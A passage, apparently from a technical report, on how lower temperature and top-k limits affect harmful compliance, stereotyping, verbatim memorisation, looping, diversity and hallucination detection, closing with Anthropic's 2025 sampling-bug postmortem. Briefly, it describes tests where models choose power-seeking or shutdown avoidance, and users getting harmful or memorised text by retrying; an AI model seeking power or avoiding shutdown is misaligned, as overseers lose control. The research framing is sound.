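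Across all 20 settings, between 18% and 28% of the prompts got more than one label, depending on the model. Changing only the seed gave these results:

| Model | Prompts with mixed labels, T = 0 | Prompts with mixed labels, T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |

Lower temperatures made the models more consistent, but the most consistent setting did not have the fewest harmful answers. Full compliance with harmful requests was lowest at a temperature of 1.0, at 3.0% of replies. Larsen suggests that this may be because some high-temperature replies were too incoherent to help anyone, which would be a poor way to make a model safer.

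Some prompts received mixed labels even at a temperature of 0, although greedy decoding makes no random draws. The judge added some noise by giving different labels to identical replies for nine Qwen 2.5 prompts, but tiny rounding differences on the graphics chips probably explain much of the variation. Qwen gave exactly the same reply with all five seeds for only 17.6% of prompts, and Llama for 73.4%. An operator who sets the temperature to 0 therefore shouldn't promise that every customer will see the same text.

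The instability was worst when the right response was debatable. In a closer analysis of Llama that used a different judge, 89% of 112 copyright requests were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 replies to each request shared a label. None of the 15 self-harm prompts were unstable. A lower temperature would make the replies to many of the copyright requests more consistent, but it would favor whichever kind of response the model already tended to give.

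Larsen also estimated how many times a persistent user would have to ask to get a fully compliant reply. Among the 454 prompt-model pairings that produced at least one such reply, the median was two attempts. Two expected attempts correspond to a compliance rate of about 50%, so in roughly half of these pairings the model complied about half the time or more. Greedy decoding would give the harmful answer on the first try in many of those cases, though it would stop simple repetition from working on prompts that the model usually refuses.

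Consistency makes the model easier for the engineer on duty to test. For Llama, a single greedy reply matched the majority label of five runs 98.7% of the time, compared with 90.3% for a single reply at a temperature of 1.0. A team that has lowered the temperature can run its list of worrying prompts once, see most of what will go wrong, and block those requests by other means.

### Rare harms in a million requests

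Harmful replies that testers never see can still occur every day in a busy product. If each request has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful reply, a test of 1,000 requests will probably find nothing, but a million requests will produce about 10 harmful replies. Even if the chance is one in a million per request, a million requests have about a 63% chance of producing at least one.

Real requests differ in how likely they are to get a harmful reply, and the expected number of harmful replies is the sum of these probabilities. Suppose a million requests fall into three groups, and each reply is again a single choice between a harmful and a harmless version.

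| Requests | Chance of harm under plain sampling | Expected harmful replies, plain sampling | T = 0.5 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 999,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| 900 | 10% | 90 | 11 | 0 |
| 100 | 60% | 60 | 69 | 100 |
| Total | | 160 | 80 | 100 |

Both settings reduce total harm here. They nearly eliminate harm from ordinary requests, which is the strongest argument for the fallback. With greedy decoding, all the remaining harm comes from the 100 worst requests and grows with their number. With more than about 250 such requests, greedy decoding would cause more harm than plain sampling.

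The operator therefore needs to know how many requests have a harmful reply as the most probable one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate such numbers from a small test. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled reply shows the unwanted behaviour. Call $Q(n)$ the level that only one query in $n$ reaches. For large $n$, they found that it often follows

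$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-d}$$

They fit $C$ and $d$ to the ten riskiest queries in the test and extend the curve to larger numbers.

For example, suppose one query in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of a harmful reply, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. Each tenfold increase in $n$ then multiplies $-\log Q$ by 0.75, so the formula gives the riskiest query in a million about a 5% chance of a harmful reply. Plain sampling would produce some harm at that scale, but greedy decoding would probably produce none, because even that query's chance is far below 50%.

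In tests on Claude models from 2024, Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000 queries. For requests about dangerous substances, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The researchers also found that the total risk at a temperature of 1 could be high even when no single query was likely to produce harm. A lower temperature should help most in this situation.

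A second experiment bears more directly on greedy decoding. The researchers wrote 100,000 system prompts for different jobs and gave the model two-option questions in which one option was bad, such as seeking power or avoiding a shutdown. They counted a system prompt as a failure if the bad option had a probability above 0.5, the point at which greedy decoding would choose it. Their forecasts of how often this happens were rough, off by a factor of about 11 on average, but a simpler statistical method was off by a factor of more than 10,000.

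As with the earlier check for modal errors, an operator has to collect the samples before lowering the temperature. The method also assumes that future queries resemble the tested ones, which may not be true during an incident, particularly if news of the fault attracts people who want to exploit it.

### Hostile and stereotyped text

The clearest reduction in hostile text appeared in old models. In *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022) had GPT-2 and GPT-Neo complete sentences about people of different genders, races, religions and sexual orientations. They varied the temperature from 0.4 to 0.9, top-k from 10 to 2,000 and top-p from 0.1 to 0.9. Settings that gave more varied text also gave more negative text, with correlations above 0.83.

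The gap between groups, however, widened at lower temperatures. When GPT-2's temperature was at the high end, 28.1% of its sentences about women and 32.9% of those about men were negative. At the low end, the figures were 15.6% and 26.6%, so the gap grew from 4.8 points to 11 even though both groups fared better. Top-k and top-p showed the same general pattern, with restrictive settings giving more benefit to groups that the model already described more favorably. Whether that counts as an improvement depends on whether the operator cares more about the amount of hostile text or about equal treatment.

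Comparable measurements for current chatbots are hard to find. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) warns that a low temperature can preserve harmful patterns when a model rewrites toxic text, so its method samples at several temperatures and picks the best candidate. This warning is a reason for the design, not a measured increase in toxicity. *When to Invoke* (2026) found that GPT-3.5 and Llama judged toxicity most evenly across social groups at a temperature of 0 on most of its datasets. That may help operators who use a model as a content filter, but it is weak evidence of how temperature affects what a chatbot writes.

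The measured effects on gender stereotypes are small or mixed. *SPAGBias* (2026) tested whether models associate particular places with men or women and found that temperature had little effect on most models. In a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek chat model, however, temperatures near zero turned almost equal probabilities for "man" and "woman" into a strong preference for one.

*Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) compared temperatures of 0.3 and 0.7 in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. When nothing earlier in the prompt suggested a gender, the model's pronouns followed cultural stereotypes more closely at 0.3. By contrast, *Neutrality Bites* (2026) found no significant difference between low, default and high temperatures in the pronouns that models gave to animals in stories. Operators therefore have little reason to expect a lower temperature to reduce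 stereotyped answers, and some reason to expect it to make the stereotyping more consistent.

### Text copied from the training data

Models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word, which can expose private details or infringe copyright. Less randomness can make this much more likely in a single reply. Suppose a model has memorised a passage of 50 tokens and gives each correct next token a probability of 95%, with one alternative at 5%. Plain sampling reproduces the whole passage 7.7% of the time, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 does so 87% of the time, and greedy decoding always does.

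In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of Nucleus Sampling on Mitigating Text Memorization*, Borec, Sadler and Schlangen (2024) tested how top-p affects the copying of training text in two small GPT-Neo models. They trained the models further on a collection in which some documents appeared up to 30 times, then gave them the start of each repeated document. For documents with 20 copies, the smaller model reproduced 69% when top-p was 0.2 and 37% when it was 0.8. With 25 copies, the figures were 97% and 78%. The looser setting helped little once a model had seen a text often enough. For an operator, the more important result is that tightening top-p, which at low values behaved much like greedy decoding, increased copying.

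A top-k limit gives less protection when a user can try repeatedly. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a passage that greedy decoding misses because one correct token ranks second. Top-k sampling with $k = 40$ reproduces it 16.2% of the time, so a user would need about six attempts on average and would have a 97% chance of seeing it within 20.

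With greedy decoding, Pythia 2.8B, an open model, reproduced 1.3% of 10,000 samples from a collection of emails from the energy company Enron. With $k = 40$ and many attempts, the share rose to as much as 9.04%. For the larger Pythia 12B, the two figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. Larger values of $k$ often did no better than greedy decoding on a single attempt, but they overtook it with more attempts.

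A lower temperature could therefore show a well-memorised passage to more customers while letting a determined user extract fewer different passages. The second effect may matter more to an operator worried about one leaked phone number, unless that number is already part of the model's most probable output. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) warns against generalising about memorisation even within a single model, because the results depend on the text and the extraction method.

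Changes to training can do better than either setting. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open model trained with a method that leaves out selected tokens so that the model can't learn long passages as unbroken sequences. The paper reports that this protection against verbatim copying worked both under greedy decoding and with top-p at 0.9 and a temperature of 1. An engineer can't switch on this protection during an incident, but could switch on a filter that compares replies with known sensitive text.

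## What do these settings cost in repetition and quality?

The most serious problem is looping, in which a model repeats the same text until it reaches its token limit. Low temperatures make loops more common, particularly in reasoning models, and a small top-k limit can make them harder to escape. Replies also become less varied, but the measured losses are modest, and a support chatbot may not need much variety. Less obviously, engineers can no longer find where the model is uncertain by sampling it repeatedly, because the samples all agree.

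### How a loop forms

Early language models often repeated themselves under greedy decoding. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) investigated why, using a 750-million-parameter model they had trained on Wikipedia articles. In one example, the model writes that a lunar crater lies on the southern edge of the northern highlands, then repeats that sentence until the passage ends.

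The researchers fed the model the same sentence up to 100 times in a row and measured the probability of each token in every copy. The model gave more than 90% of the tokens a higher probability in the second copy than in the first. The probabilities kept rising with further copies until they levelled off. This happened even with strings of random words, but faster with sentences to which the model already assigned a high probability, which are the kind that greedy decoding produces.

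A loop ends when the software draws a token that breaks the repetition. Suppose that at the end of each cycle, the model gives a probability of 0.9 to the token that restarts the loop and 0.1 to one that leaves it. Under plain sampling, the chance of ten more cycles is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. At $T = 0.5$, the two probabilities become 0.988 and 0.012 after squaring and rescaling, so the chance of ten more cycles rises to 88%, and under greedy decoding it is 100%.

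If a model has a 0.9 probability of repeating itself under plain sampling, it leaves the loop at the 10th opportunity on average. At a temperature of 0.5, it leaves at the 82nd. These figures assume that the probabilities stay fixed, but Xu and colleagues found that repetition raises the probability of repeating again. Once that probability reaches 0.99 under plain sampling, the average rises to about 100 opportunities, or about 9,800 at a temperature of 0.5.

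Top-k can make a loop permanent if several tokens continue it and the token that would end it falls below the cutoff. For example, a model might restart the same argument with "Wait", "But" or "Maybe", with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 15%, while the token that would end the loop ranks fourth at 10%. Setting $k = 3$ excludes that fourth token, so the loop never ends. The table gives the chance of ten more cycles in this case and two others. In all three, plain sampling has a 10% chance of ending the loop each cycle.

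| Setting | One token restarts, one exit at 10% | One token restarts, ten exits at 1% each | Three tokens restart, one exit at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| T = 0.5 | 88% | 99% | 75% |
| Top-k, k = 3 | 35% | 80% | 100% |
| Top-k, k = 3, with T = 0.5 | 88% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A low temperature does the most damage when the ways out of a repetition loop are spread across many unlikely tokens. It suppresses them just as effectively as it suppresses a thinly spread tail of odd tokens. Both settings act only on token probabilities, so they can't separate useful improbable tokens from bad ones.

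### Loop rates under a strict setting

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, tested something close to the safe mode. Their strict setting used a temperature of 0.1 and a top-k limit of 5, and their loose one used 1.0 and 30. They gave 20 open models 700 problems that tend to provoke loops, such as long division to hundreds of decimal places and circular logic puzzles. They also used 200 graduate-level questions from an existing test for comparison.

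| Model | Loop-prone problems, strict | Loop-prone problems, loose | Graduate-level questions, strict | Graduate-level questions, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 92.1% | 18.7% | 13.5% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20B (reasoning) | 62.1% | 25.1% | 9.5% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 35.6% | 10.7% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 47.3% | 20.9% | 6.0% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-27B-it | 15.1% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
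| Average of all 20 models | about 49% | about 19% | about 5% | 1% |

On the loop-prone problems, all 20 models looped more often under the strict setting. On the graduate-level questions, which are probably a better guide to ordinary work, the average looping rate rose from 1% to about 5%, an increase that an operator with a million requests a day would notice. But the experiment changed the temperature and the top-k limit together (and raised top-p slightly, from 0.9 to 0.95), so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

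In the chat models without built-in reasoning, nearly all the loops were endless strings of digits. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for instance, produced them on 51% of the loop-prone problems under the strict setting, but repeated whole sentences on only 1.4%. Few customers ask a support chatbot for 500 decimal places, so this kind of loop matters less there. Repeated sentences occurred mostly in reasoning models. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, they affected 61% of the problems under the strict setting and 4% under the loose one.

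Duan and colleagues also found that these loops typically begin when the model can't solve the problem but keeps going, starting one sentence after another with words such as "Wait" or "But". At first it rewords the same ideas. Then it repeats itself word for word, and its uncertainty about the next token drops almost to zero. By that point, even a temperature of 1 is unlikely to break the loop.

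Commercial models looped less. At their default settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 4.7% to 7.4% of the loop-prone problems, with or without extended reasoning. The researchers didn't test them at lower temperatures.

### Why reasoning models loop

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested temperature without changing top-k in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* They gave nine open reasoning models the problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Each model answered every problem 20 times at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1.0, with up to 30,000 tokens per answer. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same run of 30 tokens at least 20 times.

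| Model | Looping answers under greedy decoding |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

Looping became less common as the temperature rose and largely disappeared at the higher temperatures. Larger models looped less than smaller ones in the same family. Most models also looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its answers to the hardest problems and 13% of its answers to the easiest. An operator who tests a new setting on easy prompts may therefore miss the looping.

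The two Phi-4 models were an exception, looping more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then kept repeating that they were about to present it.

OpenThinker3-1.5B learned from QwQ-32B's answers, but it looped in 30% of cases, compared with 4% for its teacher. A student that had copied its teacher perfectly would loop just as rarely, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to mistakes in what the student learned. They propose two ways such mistakes lead to loops.

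One reason models repeat themselves at low temperature is that the correct next step can be harder to learn than restating an earlier fact. Suppose that at some point in a proof, the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. The student has learned that a new step is due but can't tell which of five candidates is right, so it splits the 70% evenly among them, giving each 14%. Restating the fact, at 30%, is now the most probable choice, so greedy decoding always picks it. A temperature of 0.5 raises its probability from 30% to 48%.

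In general, if the teacher restates with probability $p$ and the student can't distinguish between $n$ possible steps forward, each step gets probability $(1 - p)/n$. With $p = 0.3$, restating becomes the most likely choice once $n$ reaches 3. In the earlier refusal example, three apologies split the probability of refusing in the same way.

The other proposed cause is that a model's small errors persist. When several approaches are equally good, a model may give one a slightly higher probability and still do so after that approach has failed. Pipis and colleagues trained a small model on a maze-like puzzle with a junction of five equally promising paths. On consecutive visits to the junction, the model's top choice was the same 80% of the time. With greedy decoding, it kept retrying the same paths and solved 44% of the puzzles, compared with about 99% at the nonzero temperatures they tested.

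Raising the temperature stopped the looping in that puzzle, but it worked less well in one where the right step was hard to learn. There, the model at a temperature of 1 needed 67 steps on average, compared with 25 for a perfect learner, and reached the goal only 72% of the time. The researchers therefore call temperature a "stopgap". They have since corrected a software error in the puzzle experiments, which changed some figures but not the main conclusions or the results for the nine real models.

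How well the puzzles represent real reasoning is uncertain. In one real case, though, the researchers cut off an answer from the student, OpenThinker3-1.5B, just before its final loop and had both the student and QwQ-32B continue from there with greedy decoding. The student looped in all five attempts, while QwQ-32B made progress every time.

### What vendors and developers say

Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends keeping the temperature at its default of 1.0 because lower values may cause "looping or degraded performance", particularly on complex mathematical or reasoning tasks. It advises developers moving from an older Gemini model to remove any low temperature that their code sets. Google Cloud repeats the warning in its prompting advice. Neither page reports how often looping occurs, so an operator can't tell from them whether 0.7 is nearly as safe as 1.0 or nearly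 as bad as 0.

The advice for open reasoning models is similar but allows lower values. *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) reports that the usual recommendation for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ is a temperature of 0.5 to 0.7 or higher, to prevent repetition. A safe mode at 0.5 would be at the bottom of that range, and one at 0.1 would be far below it. A top-k limit isn't unusual for these models, however. The Qwen team recommends a top-k of 40 for QwQ.

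Some developers reject Google's advice. In a forum post titled *Gemini 3.1 pro preview & temperature setting tooltip*, one complains that at a temperature of 1.0 the model changes code it wasn't asked to change, removing logs and introducing bugs, and reports far better results at 0.3. This is one person's experience, with no measurements, but it is plausible for small edits, where the right output is mostly a copy of the existing code.

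In another forum thread, *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a developer who had the opposite experience reports that 3% to 5% of requests ended in a loop when they sent the model hundreds of programming problems. The model checked one number after another until it hit its limit of 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, and the user received part of its unfinished reasoning as the final answer. The developer's settings included a temperature of 0. A Google employee could not reproduce the fault, and nobody in the thread reported a comparison at 1.0, so the low temperature may not have been the cause.

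### Repetition penalties

An operator who needs a low temperature might try to prevent loops by penalising repeated tokens. A repetition penalty makes every token that has already appeared less likely by a fixed amount, while a frequency penalty lowers a token's logit further each time it appears. Serving software commonly offers both.

Ginart and colleagues tested both on QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and neither worked reliably. The repetition penalty worked better, but up to about 4% of answers still degenerated at low temperatures. Duan and colleagues used a mild repetition penalty in all their tests of open models, including those in which about half the answers looped.

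Stronger penalties damage normal text, because good writing also repeats tokens. Suppose a frequency penalty subtracts 0.3 from a token's logit for each appearance, and the full stop has appeared 20 times. Its logit falls by 6, which divides its odds against an unused token by $e^6$, or about 400. If the software then applies a temperature of 0.5, the reduction doubles to 12 and the odds fall by a factor of about 160,000. In a long chain of reasoning, the model would soon be unable to use common punctuation. Ginart and colleagues saw something like this in QwQ-32B, which repeated one token until the penalty grew too large, then switched to repeating another.

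A support chatbot needs to repeat some text exactly, such as order numbers, product names and web addresses. A strong repetition penalty could make it change a digit in an order number, which would be worse than an awkward sentence.

Ginart and colleagues propose a penalty based on repeated sequences. It applies to tokens that would extend a match between the latest text and the previous 512 tokens, and it is larger for longer and more recent matches. Older text drops out of the window, so ordinary words don't build up a penalty over a long answer. In their tests, the penalty removed nearly all degenerate repetition, even under greedy decoding, without lowering benchmark scores. It slowed generation by at most 0.55%.

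The penalty is therefore the most promising remedy here for someone who runs their own model, though they would have to install and check it before an incident. It still needs some tuning, since a strength of 0.1 was sometimes too weak and 0.2 sometimes too strong. It may also interfere with requests for deliberate repetition. The tests covered two models on maths and science questions.

A loop can also be interrupted after it starts. When a model had repeated a sentence three times, Duan and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Conclude now and provide the answer." Depending on the model, this let 58% to 82% of the stuck answers finish their reasoning within 4,000 tokens. The researchers did not report whether the answers were correct.

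### Adaptive truncation

Top-p and min-p keep few tokens when one token has a very high probability, as the next repeated token does in a loop. In the example with a 0.9 chance of restarting, top-p with $p = 0.9$ keeps only the restart token, so the loop can't end. Min-p with a fraction of 0.1 keeps a single exit token at 10% but removes ten exit tokens at 1% each. Once the probability of restarting reaches 0.99, both rules remove every exit.

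Adaptive truncation can indirectly reduce repetition if an operator uses it instead of a low temperature. At a temperature of 1.0, a moderate top-p or min-p setting removes most of the unlikely tokens while the model is still reasoning normally, and it leaves the relative probabilities of the remaining tokens unchanged. That should lead to fewer loops than a temperature of 0.1, though none of these studies compared the two directly.

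### Less varied answers

Temperature measurably affects variety, but other choices matter more. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, asked models for new products that college students might buy for under $50. They scored each set of 100 ideas by how much the ideas differed in meaning.

| Source of ideas | Diversity score |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
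| GPT-4o, with random personas in the prompt | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o, T = 1 | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o, T = 0 | 0.618 |
| GPT-4o, one idea per separate session | 0.452 |

Reducing GPT-4o's temperature from 1 to 0 lowered its score by 0.061 points. Adding random personas to the prompt, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, raised the score by 0.078. The choice of model made a larger difference than either change, with scores ranging from 0.495 for o3-mini to 0.756 for GPT-4 Turbo.

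The score at a temperature of 0 may look surprisingly high. The model wrote its ideas in long lists, so each idea could differ from those before it even under greedy decoding. But customers use separate sessions. When GPT-4o produced one idea per session at its default temperature, the score was only 0.452. Greedy decoding would presumably give nearly every customer the same idea.

Training can reduce diversity much more than lowering the temperature does. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), lowering a base model's temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 reduced one measure of diversity by 11%, while further training for reasoning reduced it by 62%. The lower temperature alone may have had a larger effect than 11%, because the researchers also loosened top-p from 0.7 to 0.95.

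Raising the temperature doesn't fully restore variety. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested models on open-ended prompts at temperature 2.0, with min-p to keep the text coherent, and the average similarity between a model's answers to the same prompt still typically exceeded 0.8. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that the study compared these answers with answers to unrelated prompts, which are bound to differ more. It also found that changing the prompt reliably increased diversity. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), having a model think in a mixture of languages at temperature 1.0 gave about as much variety as having it think in English at 2.0.

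The evidence that a low temperature makes writing flat is weaker. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) reports no systematic difference in style between temperatures of 0 and 1 in either of its two languages. In an early experiment for *CreativityPrism* (2025), temperature had little effect on two open models' short-story scores, though higher settings slightly improved their results on a separate creativity index. These measures apply to single texts, and someone who reads fifty replies will see repeated phrases that a reader of one may not notice.

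A lower temperature may also remove some useful speculation along with the errors. *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?* (2025) separates faulty hallucinations from inventive ones that might have some value. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.4 reduced GPT-4o mini's rate of faulty hallucinations from 5.0% to 4.5%, the largest drop in that rate among the models. DeepSeek-V3's rate of inventive hallucinations fell from 13.4% to 12.4%. Both changes are small, and inventive hallucinations are of no use to a company answering questions about refunds.

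### When repeated samples all agree

Several methods for catching errors compare a model's answers to the same question across repeated samples. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and treats a wide spread of meanings as a sign of hallucination. Self-consistency picks the most common answer. Both need the answers to differ when the model is uncertain, and a low temperature suppresses those differences.

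In the earlier example, where the model assigned a probability of 55% to a wrong answer and 35% to the right one, five samples at a temperature of 1.0 would all agree only about 6% of the time. That rises to 16% at a temperature of 0.5 and 61% at 0.2. The model has no more information at 0.2 than at 1.0, but an engineer who relies on agreement would be much more likely to trust it.

Lower temperatures can make a model's hallucinations look more certain. *HACK* (2025) measured semantic entropy in Mistral models at two temperatures and found that more of the hallucinations looked certain at 0.5 than at 1.0. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), lowering the temperature generally increased the number of questions on which all the answers had the same meaning. But raising it did not consistently make hallucinations easier to detect, because it also added variation unrelated to errors. The best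 setting depended on the set of questions.

The usual solution is to use two temperatures. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes generating the answer under test at 0.1 and the comparison samples at 1.0. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) follows the same pattern but sets the temperature to zero for the answer under test. During an incident, an operator could show customers the low-temperature answer and check it against higher-temperature samples that customers don't see. The extra samples cost money and take time, so a busy service might check only a fraction of its replies.

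Checking the token probabilities may take less computation. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) points out that the log-probabilities returned by modern serving software can be separate from the distribution used for sampling. In the example above, they could still show 55% for the wrong answer under greedy decoding. This check works only if the provider supplies log-probabilities and calculates them before applying the temperature.

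Low temperatures can also make majority voting less accurate. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) found that raising the temperature made single answers less accurate but votes over many samples more accurate. The best temperature for voting was often near 1.0, but it was lower with few samples. The same problem arises when comparing several versions of the same code. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) used a temperature of 1.0 because samples near 0 were too repetitive.

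Voting doesn't help when the model's most likely answer is wrong, though. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) proves that a vote over more and more samples converges on the most likely answer, so extra samples make a wrong result more certain in these cases. A company that already votes over samples would therefore lose some accuracy on other questions by lowering the temperature, and would still not be protected against its false returns policy.

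### Where the costs are small

These settings do the least harm when the output is short and has one right answer. A model that sorts customer emails into "refund", "delivery" and "other" needs only one or two tokens, so it has no room to loop, and the same email should always get the same label. Copying an order number or a date out of a message is similar. However, a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its one-word answer, and it can loop while writing them.

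*AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) supports a low temperature for its measurement tasks. Higher temperatures slightly lowered the models' performance and made some models less consistent. When the temperature rose from 0 to 1.5, the share of repeated runs on which Mistral Large gave consistent results fell from 97% to 83% in one task and from 91% to 61% in another.

Ordinary chat models that answer in a few sentences are also fairly low-risk. Ginart and colleagues write that recent frontier chat models largely don't need a repetition penalty, even under greedy decoding. Pipis and colleagues found very little looping in some chat models whose reasoning counterparts looped heavily, although Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did loop at times. For a support chatbot of this type, a temperature of 0.3 probably does little harm beyond reducing variety. In a reasoning model, the same change could cause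 looping that prevents customers from getting an answer.

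## Would these settings have helped when deployed models produced anomalous text?

These settings probably would not have helped in most of the documented cases. AI companies have traced several outbreaks of garbled or out-of-place text to faults in the software that runs their models. None of them reports trying a lower temperature or a top-k limit as a remedy, so the likely effect has to be inferred from the causes they published. Those causes suggest that a lower temperature would have made some of the faults worse, including one that appeared only when the temperature was 0.

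### Thai characters in English answers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that overlapped in August and early September 2025. One began on 25 August, when engineers deployed a misconfiguration to servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. A change meant to speed up the software then occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should have been rare in context. An answer to a question in English might have "สวัสดี", Thai for "hello", in the middle. Some generated code had obvious syntax errors.

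This is a corrupted distribution, the third source of error described earlier. Anthropic doesn't say how high the wrong token's probability was, and the effect of a lower temperature depends on that. It also depends on the competing tokens. A slightly lower temperature raises a token's probability whenever its logit $z_i$ is above the average logit $\bar z$, weighted by probability:

$$\frac{dp_i}{d(1/T)} = p_i\,(z_i - \bar z), \quad \text{where } \bar z = \sum_j p_j z_j$$

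Lowering the temperature can therefore make a wrong token more likely even when its probability is well below 50%. Suppose the fault gives the Thai word a probability of 30% at two different steps. At the first step, one good word has the other 70%, while at the second, seven good words have 10% each.

| Chance of the Thai word | One good word at 70% | Seven good words at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 30% | 30% |
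| T = 0.5 | 16% | 56% |
| Top-k, k = 3 | 30% | 60% |
| Top-k, k = 3, with T = 0.5 | 16% | 82% |
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 100% |

The fallback would help at steps where the model has one clear continuation, but it would do harm at steps where many continuations would be fine, such as the start of a sentence. Any reply of normal length contains both kinds of step.

Anthropic's servers already applied mild truncation, typically top-p at 0.99 or 0.999, to avoid nonsensical output, but the Thai characters still appeared. At 0.99, top-p can't remove any token with a probability above 1%, so this is weak evidence about stricter limits.

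### When the token-selecting code is at fault

The second fault was in the code that picks the most probable tokens. Anthropic's models are too large for one chip, so the probabilities for a single step are spread across many chips, and sorting them takes time. The company used an approximate top-k operation, which finds the most probable tokens quickly but may make mistakes about the least likely ones.

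On 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates), Anthropic deployed a rewrite of its sampling code that exposed a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. The approximate operation then sometimes returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and believes it may have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

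The damage is easy to see at the peaked step from the earlier example, where the support chatbot has written "within 30" and "days" has a probability of 96%. If the software loses "days", the remaining 4% becomes the whole distribution:

| Setting, with "days" missing | "day" | "рабочих" | Two other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| T = 0.5 | 72% | 18% | 9% |
| Top-k, k = 3 | 56% | 28% | 17% |
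| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The Russian word's probability rises from 1% to 25%. A lower temperature helps a little here, and greedy decoding produces "within 30 day", which is only a grammatical slip. But the second-best token isn't always harmless. If the chatbot is answering whether a customer can return an opened item, and the software loses a "Yes" token that had a probability of 90%, greedy decoding will very likely say "No". The reply would read well, so nobody would notice that the software was broken.

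Adding a top-k limit is even less reliable, because the server may use the same faulty operation to apply it. If that operation returns only wrong candidates, the server cannot sample the right one at any temperature.

An older fault suggests that greedy decoding itself may be risky. In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was 0. The models computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits, so different operations could give different tokens the highest probability.

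A simplified example shows how this can happen. The 16-bit format, bf16, stores 0.6 as about 0.6016. Suppose one operation records the highest probability as 0.6016, and another then keeps only tokens whose 32-bit probability is at least that high. The top token's 32-bit probability is 0.6000, so the second operation drops it.

An operator who switched from a temperature of 1 to 0 during an unrelated incident would have triggered this fault. Anthropic deployed a workaround at the time. Its engineers removed it in the August 2025 rewrite because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. They found only afterward that the workaround had also been hiding the approximate top-k bug.

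### What Anthropic did, and why its tests missed the faults

Anthropic rolled back the misconfiguration on 2 September, the new token-selection code for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, and the same code for Opus 3 on 12 September. It rolled the code back for Sonnet 4 too, as a precaution, although its engineers couldn't reproduce the bug there. It also replaced approximate top-k with exact top-k and moved some operations to 32-bit precision, which slightly reduced efficiency.

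The company also added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. These tests work at any temperature. An operator could run them on live replies, since software can easily detect Thai script in an English answer, but they would miss a wrong "No" because it contains no unexpected characters.

Changing the sampling settings would not have corrected the remaining fault in the postmortem, a routing error. From 5 August, some short Sonnet 4 requests were sent to servers set up for inputs of up to a million tokens. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than others. Anthropic corrected the routing.

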